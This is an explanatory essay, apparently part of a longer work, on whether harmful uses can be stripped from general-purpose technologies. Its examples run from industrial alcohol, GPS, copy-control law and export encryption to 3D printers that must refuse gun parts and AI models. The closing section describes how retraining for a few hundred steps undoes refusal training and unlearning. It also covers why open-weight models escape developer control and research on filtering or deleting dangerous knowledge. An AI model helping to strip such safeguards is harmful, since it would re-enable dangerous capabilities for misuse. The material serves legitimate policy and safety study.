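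| Toxic chemicals | Purpose and quantity | Treaty ban, lists, inspections | 72,304 declared tonnes destroyed; hidden stocks and attacks remain |
| Industrial alcohol | Drinkability | Additives and permits | Leaks and poisonings under Prohibition; few problems once drink was legal |
| GPS signal | Accuracy for all civilians | Deliberate errors | Corrections defeated it; ended in 2000 |
| GPS receivers | High speed in the air | Export licences, built-in cut-offs | Little cost to ordinary users; effect on missiles unknown |

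Selective Availability and the receiver limit had the same aim, but Selective Availability affected ordinary users far more. A missile travels much faster than a car, and a chip can detect that speed without knowing who owns the receiver. Reducing accuracy, however, affects everyone who uses GPS. Alcohol is an intermediate case. Drinking it is physically different from burning it or dissolving varnish in it, so an additive can make it undrinkable without spoiling it for those other uses. But perfumes need alcohol close to the drinkable product, and most of the diversion to drinking happened there.

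Making industrial alcohol physically different, by adding methanol, did not by itself stop people from drinking it. The methanol was as poisonous in 1934 as in 1927, but it killed far fewer people because they no longer had a strong reason to drink it. Removing a feature can be done quite crudely if it only has to discourage people who have a decent alternative. If people are willing to pay a chemist to undo the removal, regulators also need inspectors and permits, and some people will still get around them.

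The speed limit on receivers works only if weapons fly faster than civilian aircraft, and some do not. The long-range attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine in large numbers fly at around 200 kilometres an hour, slower than a light aircraft. A limit low enough to stop them would also disable the receivers in ordinary planes. Armies instead try to jam the drones' navigation signals, which also affects nearby airliners and ships.

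## Laws on copying devices, encryption and programmable radios

A satellite-navigation chip can measure its own speed, but a video recorder cannot detect whether its owner is legally allowed to copy a film. Film and music companies have still asked courts, Congress and regulators to require changes to recording machines. Police and intelligence agencies have asked for changes to encryption, and the American telecoms regulator has demanded changes to radios.

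### The Betamax test

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They sought nothing from the people who taped their programmes, but asked the court to order Sony to pay damages and either stop selling the machine or alter it so that it could not record copyrighted broadcasts.

The studios had a reasonable case. An appeals court agreed that people bought the Betamax mainly to copy television, nearly all of which was under copyright. Suing viewers one household at a time was also impractical.

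The film studios lost 5–4 in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Under the majority's test, the seller of a copying device is not responsible for customers' infringement if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The majority borrowed the test from patent law and quoted a warning from a 1912 opinion that a stricter rule "would block the wheels of commerce".

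Most owners used the Betamax for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once later and then erase. In the studios' own survey, 75.4% of owners used the machine this way at least half the time. The Supreme Court's majority held that this was legal even without permission, and many copyright owners had no objection. One educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to 107 programmes and allowed some home taping of 62 of them. Fred Rogers, who made the most widely carried programme on public television, testified that taping it was a service to families. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television, so an order against the recorder would have let them decide whether viewers could tape everyone else's programmes.

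The Betamax test is much cruder than the cost test for changing a tool, because a court applying it doesn't have to weigh piracy against honest use or ask whether a modest redesign would stop some of the piracy. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun suggested such a redesign, a recorder that broadcasters could jam for particular programmes. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, as Blackmun wanted, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor later switched. Americans had bought about 10 million video recorders by then, up from 800,000 at the time of the trial.

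The studios had failed to prove at trial that home taping would hurt them. If they had won in 1984, they might have damaged the home video market, which by about 1990 was earning them more than cinemas were.

The law still applied to what companies and viewers did with copying devices. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster. Its software had lawful uses, but the company had encouraged unlawful ones by courting people looking for pirated music.

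In March 2026 the court extended the Betamax approach from products to services. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for it over two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the justices unanimously threw out the award. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that a provider is now liable only if it encourages infringement or sells a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement isn't enough. Ochoa objects that Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas Cox knew which accounts the complaints were about and could have closed them. That seems right, and because closing an account would have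 left the internet working for everybody else, it means the court protected Cox for a reason that has little to do with general-purpose technology.

### Digital recorders, and the computers Congress left out

Cassette hiss gets worse each time a copy is copied, which naturally limited repeated copying. Digital recorders removed that limit, and record companies worried that people could make thousands of perfect copies from one disc. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include controls that restrict making copies from copies.

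The Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 101*, required every digital audio recorder sold to consumers to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This system reads a code that accompanies the music. It lets an owner copy an original disc as often as they like, but marks each copy so that other recorders will not copy it again. The Act also banned devices and services whose main purpose was to defeat the system. Manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% on each recorder, normally between $1 and $8, and 3% on blank discs and tapes. In return, record companies could not sue manufacturers for making recorders or consumers for taping music at home.

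This was a mild form of feature removal. Someone who wanted a tape for the car could still make one, and the restriction applied to the copies of copies that worried the industry.

But the Act covered only machines whose recording function was mainly for copying music. Computers were exempt because theirs is mainly for data and programs. The exemption mattered once people could compress a song into an MP3 file about a twelfth of its original size and send it over the internet.

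In 1998 record companies tried to stop the Rio, a cassette-sized portable player that held an hour of music. They argued that it was a digital recorder without the copy control required by the Audio Home Recording Act. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) ruled for an appeals court that the Rio was not a digital recorder under the Act, because it copied songs from a computer's hard drive. The Act covered copying from objects that hold only sounds and closely related material, such as CDs, and a hard drive also holds other programs. The trial judge had worried that this reading would let any recorder escape the Act by passing its music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that result and wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

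Adding the copy control would also have done nothing to limit copying. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the system treated music without codes as an original, so a compliant Rio would have labelled these songs as fit for further copying. The actual Rio allowed less copying than the law did, because it could not send songs to any other device.

The same gap appeared in cars. A group that collects the royalties sued General Motors, Ford and their suppliers over dashboard systems that copied CDs onto a hard drive. The trial court ruled for the carmakers, describing the Act as a compromise in which the music industry had knowingly left computer technology out (*Alliance of Artists & Recording Cos. v. Gen. Motors Co*, D.D.C. 2018). Edwards (2020), writing for the appeals court in Washington, also ruled for them, because the drives held programs as well as songs.

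The Act worked as intended on the machines it covered. But few Americans bought digital tape or MiniDisc recorders, and by 1999 anyone who wanted to copy music had a PC. Nearly all the copying the Act was supposed to prevent had moved to computers, in the same way that much OxyContin misuse later moved to other drugs. Congress could have closed the gap only by requiring copy controls in every computer, and the computer industry would never have agreed to the compromise on those terms.

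### The ban on breaking digital locks

In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress instead let publishers choose their own digital locks and gave those locks legal protection. The Act bans getting round a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or selling tools to defeat either access locks or locks that prevent copying.

A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly to break digital locks, if it has only limited commercial value for anything else, or if the seller markets it for lock-breaking. Software can therefore pass the Betamax test and still break this law. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling a DVD-copying program, although customers could use it to back up films they had bought. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular acts of lock-breaking, and has let people unlock their phones to install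 other software. The exemptions don't cover selling the tools, so a phone owner may be allowed to break a lock but unable to buy a tool for it legally.

The best argument for the law is that copy locks let companies offer cheaper deals. A company can rent out a film for a few dollars only if most customers can't keep a copy, and most could keep one if every electronics shop sold a device that removes the lock.

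Doctorow described how each lock created a need for another rule. A company that encrypts a film has to stop viewers from saving the decrypted version and from finding the key inside the player. It then has to stop those who succeed from sharing the film, the key or the method. The law failed to stop the sharing. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. An American court ordered a hackers' magazine to take it down and to stop linking to it, but copies had already spread across the internet. A pirate site also needs only one unlocked copy of a film, because people who download that copy don't have to break the encryption themselves.

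The ban on unlocking tools kept them out of shops but did not end large-scale piracy. By 2009 the big record companies had stopped putting locks on most downloads. Film and music streaming services still use locks and have done well, but it is unclear how much of their success comes from the law and how much from offering a cheap, convenient product.

Other companies soon tried to use the ban for purposes unrelated to piracy. Lexmark sued over chips that let rival toner cartridges work in its printers, and a maker of garage-door openers sued over a competing remote control. Both lost on appeal in 2004, but only after putting their competitors through expensive lawsuits.

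One little-known clause of the 1998 law did change a device, by requiring new VHS recorders to respond to a signal on commercial tapes that spoiled any attempt to copy them. This was close to what Blackmun had suggested, and it was fairly easy because a VHS recorder was a specialised product.

### The broadcast flag

With the arrival of digital television, the industry again sought rules for devices. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and radio, approved a "broadcast flag", a short code that a station could add to a programme. From July 2005, the rule would have required every new digital receiver to recognise the code and send the programme only to approved recorders and screens with protection against copying.

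The FCC feared that without a broadcast flag, studios would keep their best programmes off free television and sell them to cable channels, which could encrypt them. It had some reason to fear this, because Viacom, which owned CBS, had threatened to stop broadcasting in high definition if there was no flag by the summer of 2003.

The flag alone could not have prevented copying, because stations would still have broadcast the pictures unencrypted and any receiver built to ignore the flag could have recorded them. To make the flag work, the FCC also required receivers to resist tampering by their owners. Hobbyists had already written free software that turned a PC and a simple radio circuit into a digital television. Because anyone could edit that software to ignore the flag, the rule left no legal way to sell a product built on it.

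The American Library Association and others sued, and in May 2005 a court struck the rule down before it took effect. Edwards wrote that opinion too. He held that Congress had given the FCC power over broadcasting, but that this power did not cover what a machine does with a programme after receiving it. He did not discuss whether the flag was a good idea.

The broadcast flag rule never took effect, so it can't be judged by its results. But the prediction behind it was wrong. CBS and the other networks kept broadcasting in high definition without a flag.

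### Clipper and the weak export keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the same mathematics protects bank transfers and drug dealers' messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a telephone chip called Clipper, which would encrypt calls strongly but still allow wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed it. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. At the start of every call, the chip would transmit a block of data. With a warrant and both halves of the chip's key, the police could use this data to recover the key to that conversation.

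Clipper would have given ordinary people stronger encryption than most of what they could then buy, and the police would have gained no new legal power to listen.

However, using the chip was voluntary, so criminals could choose other products, including PGP, a free encryption program available on the internet since 1991. Foreign customers did not want phones whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep Clipper's strong encryption while sending a block of data from which police could not recover the key. AT&T sold few Clipper phones, mostly to the government itself, and officials dropped the plan within a few years.

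Export law had more effect. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and software companies could easily get export permission only if they limited keys to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and 3.4 × 10^38 128-bit keys. A thousand computers that each tried a million keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in 18 minutes but would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

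Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message from the weak version in eight days, mostly with ordinary office workstations.

The export rule was supposed to keep foreign communications readable, and for some years it probably helped, because American companies dominated the software market and most people abroad used the encryption that came with their browser. The rule was less effective against people who made an effort to protect their communications. An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, gave away a program that restored full-strength encryption in Netscape's export version. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals without making the country safer. The government moved commercial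 encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export strong products to most of the world after a review.

Many web servers and browsers still supported the weak export-grade keys after the rule ended, in case they had to connect to an old machine. A browser and a server must agree on an encryption method before they exchange anything private. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK in this process. An attacker positioned between the two could make them use an export-grade key, even though both supported much stronger ones, and then break that key. About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's. In May another team reported a similar flaw, Logjam, which affected about 8% of the most popular encrypted sites. Software companies fixed both flaws by removing the old methods.

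Officials in the 1990s had tried to weaken encryption only for foreigners, but 15 years after the export rule ended, the weakened encryption was endangering Americans who shopped online. Few officials would have expected this when the rule was in force. Engineers could remove the weakness from new products in a day, but they had no list of all the old products that contained it.

### Access to encrypted messages in 2026

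Governments now worry mostly about messaging apps. In an app with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp or Signal, only the phones at each end hold the keys, so the company can't read the messages even if a court orders it to. For about a century, police with a warrant could open a suspect's letters or tap the phone. The police argue, fairly, that no legislature ever voted to put conversations beyond the reach of a warrant, and that people who abuse children are among those who benefit from this encryption.

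Security researchers mostly reply that others can also exploit any access built for the police. They gained a strong example in 2024, when American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several telephone companies. A 1994 law had required those companies to make their networks easy to wiretap, and in some cases the hackers got into the wiretapping systems. An FBI official was then among those advising Americans to use encrypted apps.

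Britain has gone further than any other large democracy in restricting encryption. A 2016 law lets ministers secretly order a company to remove its encryption, and in early 2025 it emerged that they had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August the American intelligence chief announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers had reported a new order limited to British users. So far, the measure has made law-abiding people in Britain less secure, while anyone with something to hide can still back up a phone another way.

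In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, even in encrypted conversations. The likely method was to have each phone compare pictures with a list of known images before encrypting them. This leaves the encryption intact, but it has the usual weakness of filters for known files, and whoever controls the list could add other material to it. After three years of argument, the EU's governments agreed in November 2025 on a version that leaves scanning voluntary. The European Parliament had already voted to exclude encrypted messages, so neither side was asking for compulsory scanning of them when negotiations on the final law began at the start of 2026. At that time the United States had no general law requiring access to encrypted data.

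Police have had more success by targeting particular users. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators hacked EncroChat, a company whose expensive encrypted phones were popular with organised criminals. By 2023, European police had counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests. The operation did this without weakening encryption for everyone else, though it intruded on any customers who had done nothing wrong, and defence lawyers have challenged the evidence in several countries.

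### Radios that software can change

The FCC used to approve a radio once, at the factory, because a baby monitor could not later become another kind of device. Doctorow pointed out that this is no longer true of software-defined radios, in which a program sets the frequency and power. A new program could turn the baby monitor into a transmitter that interferes with air traffic control. He said the FCC had asked whether all such radios should sit inside locked computers, which he saw as a step towards locking every PC.

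The FCC's actual rules were narrower. From 2001 it required makers of software-defined radios to ensure that owners could load only software that kept the radio within its approved limits. In 2007 it added that a company relying entirely on open-source code for this protection would find it hard to get approval, since anybody can study and change such code. Many security engineers disagree and think security software is safer if outsiders have looked for its faults.

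The dispute later extended to home Wi-Fi routers. Some routers share frequencies with the radars that warn airports of sudden, dangerous changes in the wind, so they must switch channels when they detect a radar. From 2009 the FCC investigated interference with these radars in Puerto Rico and elsewhere, and often traced it to internet providers whose outdoor transmitters had the wrong settings. In 2014 it ordered manufacturers to prevent anyone from changing a router's software in ways that would make it break the radio limits.

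The aim was sound, because landing an airliner safely in a thunderstorm matters more than downloading a film over the same frequency. Most of the people causing interference were careless, not malicious, so a simple barrier could be expected to stop many of them.

In its 2015 instructions to manufacturers, the FCC asked them to explain how they kept out replacement software such as DD-WRT, a free system that many owners install to add functions or to fix security holes after the manufacturer has stopped fixing them. DD-WRT runs the whole router, and the radio limits are a small part of that. After network engineers protested, the FCC removed the reference to DD-WRT and said it was concerned only with the radio. But locking all the software was still the cheapest way to comply, and TP-Link, one of the largest manufacturers, began doing so on routers for the American market.

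In August 2016 TP-Link and the FCC settled a case about some TP-Link routers that let owners choose a foreign country in the settings and so transmit above the US power limit. Under the settlement, TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to investigate, with chip makers and open-source programmers, how its routers could accept third-party software and still comply with the radio rules.

The two demands are compatible because a router, unlike a PC running spreadsheets, has a removable feature. Its transmitter is a separate component whose output engineers can measure. Linksys, a rival, worked with its chip supplier to keep the power and frequency limits apart from the main software, so that owners could replace the rest. Doctorow's fear that a whole computer would end up locked came true for some products for a while, but this design made such a lock unnecessary.

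It is harder to establish whether any of this has protected the radars, because the FCC was also fining operators of badly set transmitters in those years and there is no obvious way to separate the two effects. The rule does not stop someone who wants to cause interference, since programmable transmitters are sold as laboratory equipment for a few hundred dollars. To catch such people, the FCC relies on the older method of sending out engineers with direction-finding antennas to trace the signal to its source.

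## The New York and California laws on 3D printers that must refuse gun parts

In 2026 New York became the first American state to pass a law requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, and California soon followed. Doctorow had predicted in 2011 that there would be demands to restrict computer-controlled machine tools. A 3D printer builds objects from thin layers of plastic or other material, and the same nozzle and motors make toys, artificial limbs and pistol frames. Unlike a Wi-Fi router, it has no separate part that engineers could restrict to prevent one use, such as making guns.

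### Homemade guns, and how many of them come from printers

The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars, according to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, an Associated Press report. Gun designs are easy to find online. A homemade gun usually has no serial number, and its maker avoids the background check that a licensed dealer must run. People call such weapons "ghost guns".

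The Justice Department reported that the number of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, and it connected them to nearly 1,700 homicides. But Lieb notes that the department did not specify how many came from 3D printers. Many people assembled these guns from parts kits, like those in the *VanDerStok* case. Some of the rise may also reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting homemade guns.

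Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group that sponsored California's bill, counted printed guns separately and found that police in 20 cities with five years of records recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024 (WUFT, 2025). These are a small share of all the guns found at crime scenes. Everytown's Nick Suplina said in The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) that recoveries in some cities were doubling or tripling every year, much as those of kit guns once did. The total for the 20 cities rose more slowly, by an average of just under 80% a year.

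California's legislators also considered individual arrests, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) describes several. In October 2025 officers searched the home of a man on probation for domestic violence and found a printer still running in a closet, two loaded guns and 35 devices for turning semi-automatic weapons into machine guns. A San Jose teenager had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited a seizure in Santa Rosa of three printers and 167 firearms, but 150 of the firearms had obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 were probably factory guns, since a printed gun normally has no serial number to remove, and a law on printers would not have prevented anyone from getting them.

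### How a blueprint detector should work

A person who wants to print something starts with a digital model of it. A program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and turns them into a list of movements for the nozzle. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, then carries out the movements. A blueprint detector adds a check before printing starts:

1. The detector reads the model or the list of movements and works out the shape of the object.
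2. It reduces the shape to measurements, such as its dimensions and the size and spacing of its holes.
3. It compares these with a library of known gun parts and scores how closely the object resembles each one.
4. If any score is above a set limit, the printer refuses the job.

Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College quoted by Lieb, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

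Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of check, because a print job is normally a finite list of movements from which a checker can work out the finished shape. But the shape often doesn't show what the object is for. A tube, for example, could be a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing.

Colour photocopiers that won't copy banknotes are probably the closest working example. Many detect a pattern of small rings that central banks print on their notes so that machines can recognise them. People who design guns for home printing won't add such a mark to their files, so a printer has to identify gun parts by shape alone.

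The check also works only if the owner can't bypass it, so the printer has to reject any unchecked job. California's early drafts described two main ways to do this. A manufacturer could build the detector into the firmware, or it could put the detector in a slicer and make the printer accept jobs only from that slicer. Many owners use free slicers whose code anyone can edit to remove the detector. A manufacturer using the second method would therefore have to block those slicers or find a way for them to prove that a job had passed the check. Either way, the owner gets the kind of lock that Doctorow objected to.

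### New York's law

New York's law is part of a budget bill signed on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The same bill created crimes for using 3D printers to make ghost guns. The sales rule, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state unless the printer has blocking technology.

The ban has no fixed starting date. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), officials have 90 days to convene a group of experts, who then have a year to recommend standards. The state's criminal justice agency has nine months after that to issue rules, and the ban begins a year after the rules are issued. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban will begin around the middle of 2029. If the experts report that the technology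 is not feasible, the state need not issue any rules until they find that it is.

New York defines a 3D printer broadly enough to include machines that cut shapes out of solid material, such as computer-controlled mills, which can make gun parts from metal. This prevents buyers from avoiding the rule by choosing a mill instead of a printer, but it also extends the rule to many workshops. The only exemption is for buyers who hold both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, and who get written permission from the attorney general. A factory making aircraft parts therefore cannot buy a mill without a gun-part detector.

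The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. The agency has to prevent leaks and misuse, because the library would be just as useful to someone who wanted to print a gun.

### What California dropped from its bill

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 2047, was much stricter in its first version, in February 2026, than in the one that passed. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) includes the successive versions. Under the first, the state's Department of Justice would have tested and certified detectors and published a list of approved printers. Manufacturers would have needed software that could stop even "a technically skilled user" from evading the detector, although the bill did not demand a perfect success rate. Disabling a detector to make guns would have been a crime.

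The Assembly dropped state certification and the requirement to stop skilled users before it passed the bill in May. In July and August, senators removed most of the remaining provisions, including the state's list of printers and the one that made it a crime to disable a detector. Both houses approved the final text on 31 August, the Senate by 29 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 60 to 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September as Chapter 461 of the year's statutes.

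| | New York | California's first draft | California's final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines covered** | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers | 3D printers |
| **Source of the standard** | State agency, advised by experts | Department of Justice | Department of Justice, once ASTM has published a standard |
| **Start of the sales ban** | One year after the rules | 1 March 2029 | One year after the rules |
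| **Exemptions** | Licensed gunsmiths, with permission | Printers sold only to licensed gun makers, police and military users, or certain industrial firms | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |
| **Penalty for sellers** | $5,000 a machine, for members of the gun industry | Up to $25,000 a violation | None specified |

From July 2027 at the latest, the Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards for industry, has published a standard for blocking technology. If a published standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue rules, and the ban begins a year after that. A standard found in July 2027 could therefore lead to a ban in mid-2030, or sooner if officials worked quickly. One published just before the cut-off date of 1 July 2029 might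 not lead to a ban until 2032. If ASTM has published nothing by the cut-off, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never begin. Lieb's June report gave 2029 as the earliest start, based on a draft the Senate later replaced.

ASTM had not written the standard by October, when Morales (2026) covered the act in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*. Manufacturers usually help write ASTM's standards, but the act cannot make them finish this one, and a company that dislikes the law has a reason to hope they don't.

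Once California's ban begins, nobody may sell a printer without blocking technology, even second-hand. The exemption for existing machines, which Morales and Udinmwen (2026) both reported in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, therefore covers only people who keep their printers. The June draft also exempted private sales of older printers, but the final text does not. The department can create further exceptions, so it could restore that one.

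The final act also sets no penalty for breaking the ban, although officials may be able to enforce it under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### The arguments for and against

California already forbids people to make guns without a licence, and officials can sue those who distribute files for printing them. Everytown argues that such laws rely on prohibition and deterrence, while a printer that blocks the job prevents the gun from being made. The argument seems most persuasive for teenagers, who may have planned little beyond downloading a file. Police in Santa Rosa have arrested a 14-year-old for making a gun with a 3D printer. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said the requirement could be "a complete game changer".

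Everytown told California's legislators that the technology already exists. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-search software, told Lieb that it was mature and ready to use for this purpose. Physna could profit from such a law, but his claim has some basis, because engineers do use this kind of search to find similar parts in a catalogue. But nobody disguises the parts in an engineering catalogue, whereas a gun designer who knows about the detector can keep changing a design until it passes.

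Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lieb that more aggressive detectors would block more harmless objects, such as pipes or an S-shaped wall hanger, which might look like a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks rather like a gun. Blocking it would deprive people of a harmless design, but allowing it would give gun designers a shape to imitate. Because gun parts are presumably a tiny share of what people print, even an accurate detector would block more harmless prints than gun parts.

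Mir also objected that some detectors might send each design to a remote computer for checking. An inventor would then have to share the design of an unreleased product with another company to print a prototype. A detector that ran entirely inside the printer would avoid this, but cheap printers have little computing power to spare.

Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and that it was mostly a political statement. Decker expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Millions of printers without detectors already exist, and hobbyists can build new ones from ordinary motors and circuit boards.

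California's bill drew an unlikely mix of opponents, including the National Rifle Association, the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, the printer manufacturer Prusa and several aerospace companies. The final amendments hurt the aerospace companies by removing the exemption for printers sold only to firms like them.

Opponents may also challenge the laws in court. The California committee saw little conflict with the right to bear arms, because the bill regulates the sale of printers, not guns. It was less sure about free speech, since American courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech. In 2026 a federal appeals court considering New Jersey's ban on distributing files for printed guns held that code must express something to be protected as speech.

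Decker's objection is strongest for people who really want a gun, and much weaker for people who would give up the first time a printer refused. The additives in industrial alcohol also deter mainly people with little reason to remove them. Nobody knows how many makers of printed guns would give up that easily, though a curious 14-year-old might and the man with 35 conversion devices probably would not have.

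### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Testers could answer much of this before either ban begins. They could estimate the loss to honest users by running a detector on a large sample of ordinary designs and counting how many it blocked. They could also measure how hard the detector is to evade by paying skilled people to redesign gun parts until it accepted them, and recording how long that took.

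To judge whether a ban works, police would need to count printed guns separately, starting several years before it takes effect so that there are earlier figures to compare with. Even if the count fell, researchers would have to check whether gun crime fell too, because people might switch to kits, milled guns or stolen guns, as many OxyContin users switched to other drugs.

Researchers may be unable to measure the law's effect by comparing New York with states that have no ban. Manufacturers may find it cheaper to put the same detector in every printer they sell in America, which would leave no unaffected states for comparison. Printers and guns also cross state lines easily.

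The printers that police seize along with guns could provide more direct evidence. If the detectors work, police should seize fewer printers with guns, and fewer of those printers should be new ones with the detector still running. If police seize just as many, but the machines are older or altered, gun makers have found a way round the law.

California's June draft required the state to set acceptable rates for both missed gun parts and false alarms. The final act has no such requirement, so ASTM and the Department of Justice will decide whether manufacturers have to measure either rate.

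## Can a dangerous ability be removed from an AI model?

A language model has no separate part that only explains how to spread a virus, just as a 3D printer has no part that makes only guns. But AI developers can influence which abilities a model has, because it can do only what it learned in training and they choose the training. Printer manufacturers lack this option, since a printer can make any shape within its physical limits from its first day of use.

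### Why an ability has no part of its own

A language model starts out as millions or billions of random numbers, called parameters. The training program has the model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. It then measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training on a page about measles adjusts largely the same parameters as training on a page about tax law. After many such adjustments, what the model has learned about viruses is spread across parameters it also uses for grammar and arithmetic. This knowledge is a capability in the sense used earlier for computers, and an engineer who tried to remove it would usually damage something else.

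Most developers therefore train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in place. Some researchers try "unlearning", which means adjusting a finished model until it gets worse at one subject. Further training tends to undo both kinds of change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that a few hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, had been enough to reverse the effects of existing techniques.

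A company can control who retrains its model if it keeps the model on its own servers. It loses that control if it releases the model as open-weight, which lets anyone download and alter the parameters, and it cannot recall the copies.

A model that refuses dangerous requests resembles Doctorow's computer with a lock on it, because refusal restricts an ability the model still has. But a PC can run a spreadsheet program written after it was built, whereas a model trained without any virology texts starts with no knowledge of virology to restrict.

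### Leaving the data out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Oxford University and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a developer can limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons by filtering its training data. They measured that knowledge indirectly, using harmless questions from related areas of biology, such as which virus best carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

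Their full filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents had too few of these terms to need a second look, and stayed in.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and removed those it scored as too close to the subject.

The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped this stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

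The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

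O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, which was more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid the best of those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. The researchers accept that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, since it is less than 0.06% of what the models were originally trained on.

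Filtering also fails if the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with a particular scientific abstract, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. They argue that somebody who can find such a text could read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about a small model answering quiz questions, but a more capable model could explain and combine papers that a novice would not understand.

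The model got worse at some legitimate biology, although the general tests showed no loss of ability. The team counted lower scores on the stand-in questions as success, but those questions are themselves harmless, and someone developing a gene therapy might well want to ask them. The strict filter also removed a good deal of ordinary text, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, so the result may not hold for a leading model.

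### Giving the ability a part that can be deleted

Any filter depends on labels, which are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of those it flagged belonged to the subject. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but also let more dangerous text through.

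Shilov and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead tried to confine the unwanted knowledge to one place during training and then delete it. Their method reserves a few parameters in every layer of the model, and training on text labelled as unwanted can change only those. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on text with no clear label can change any parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

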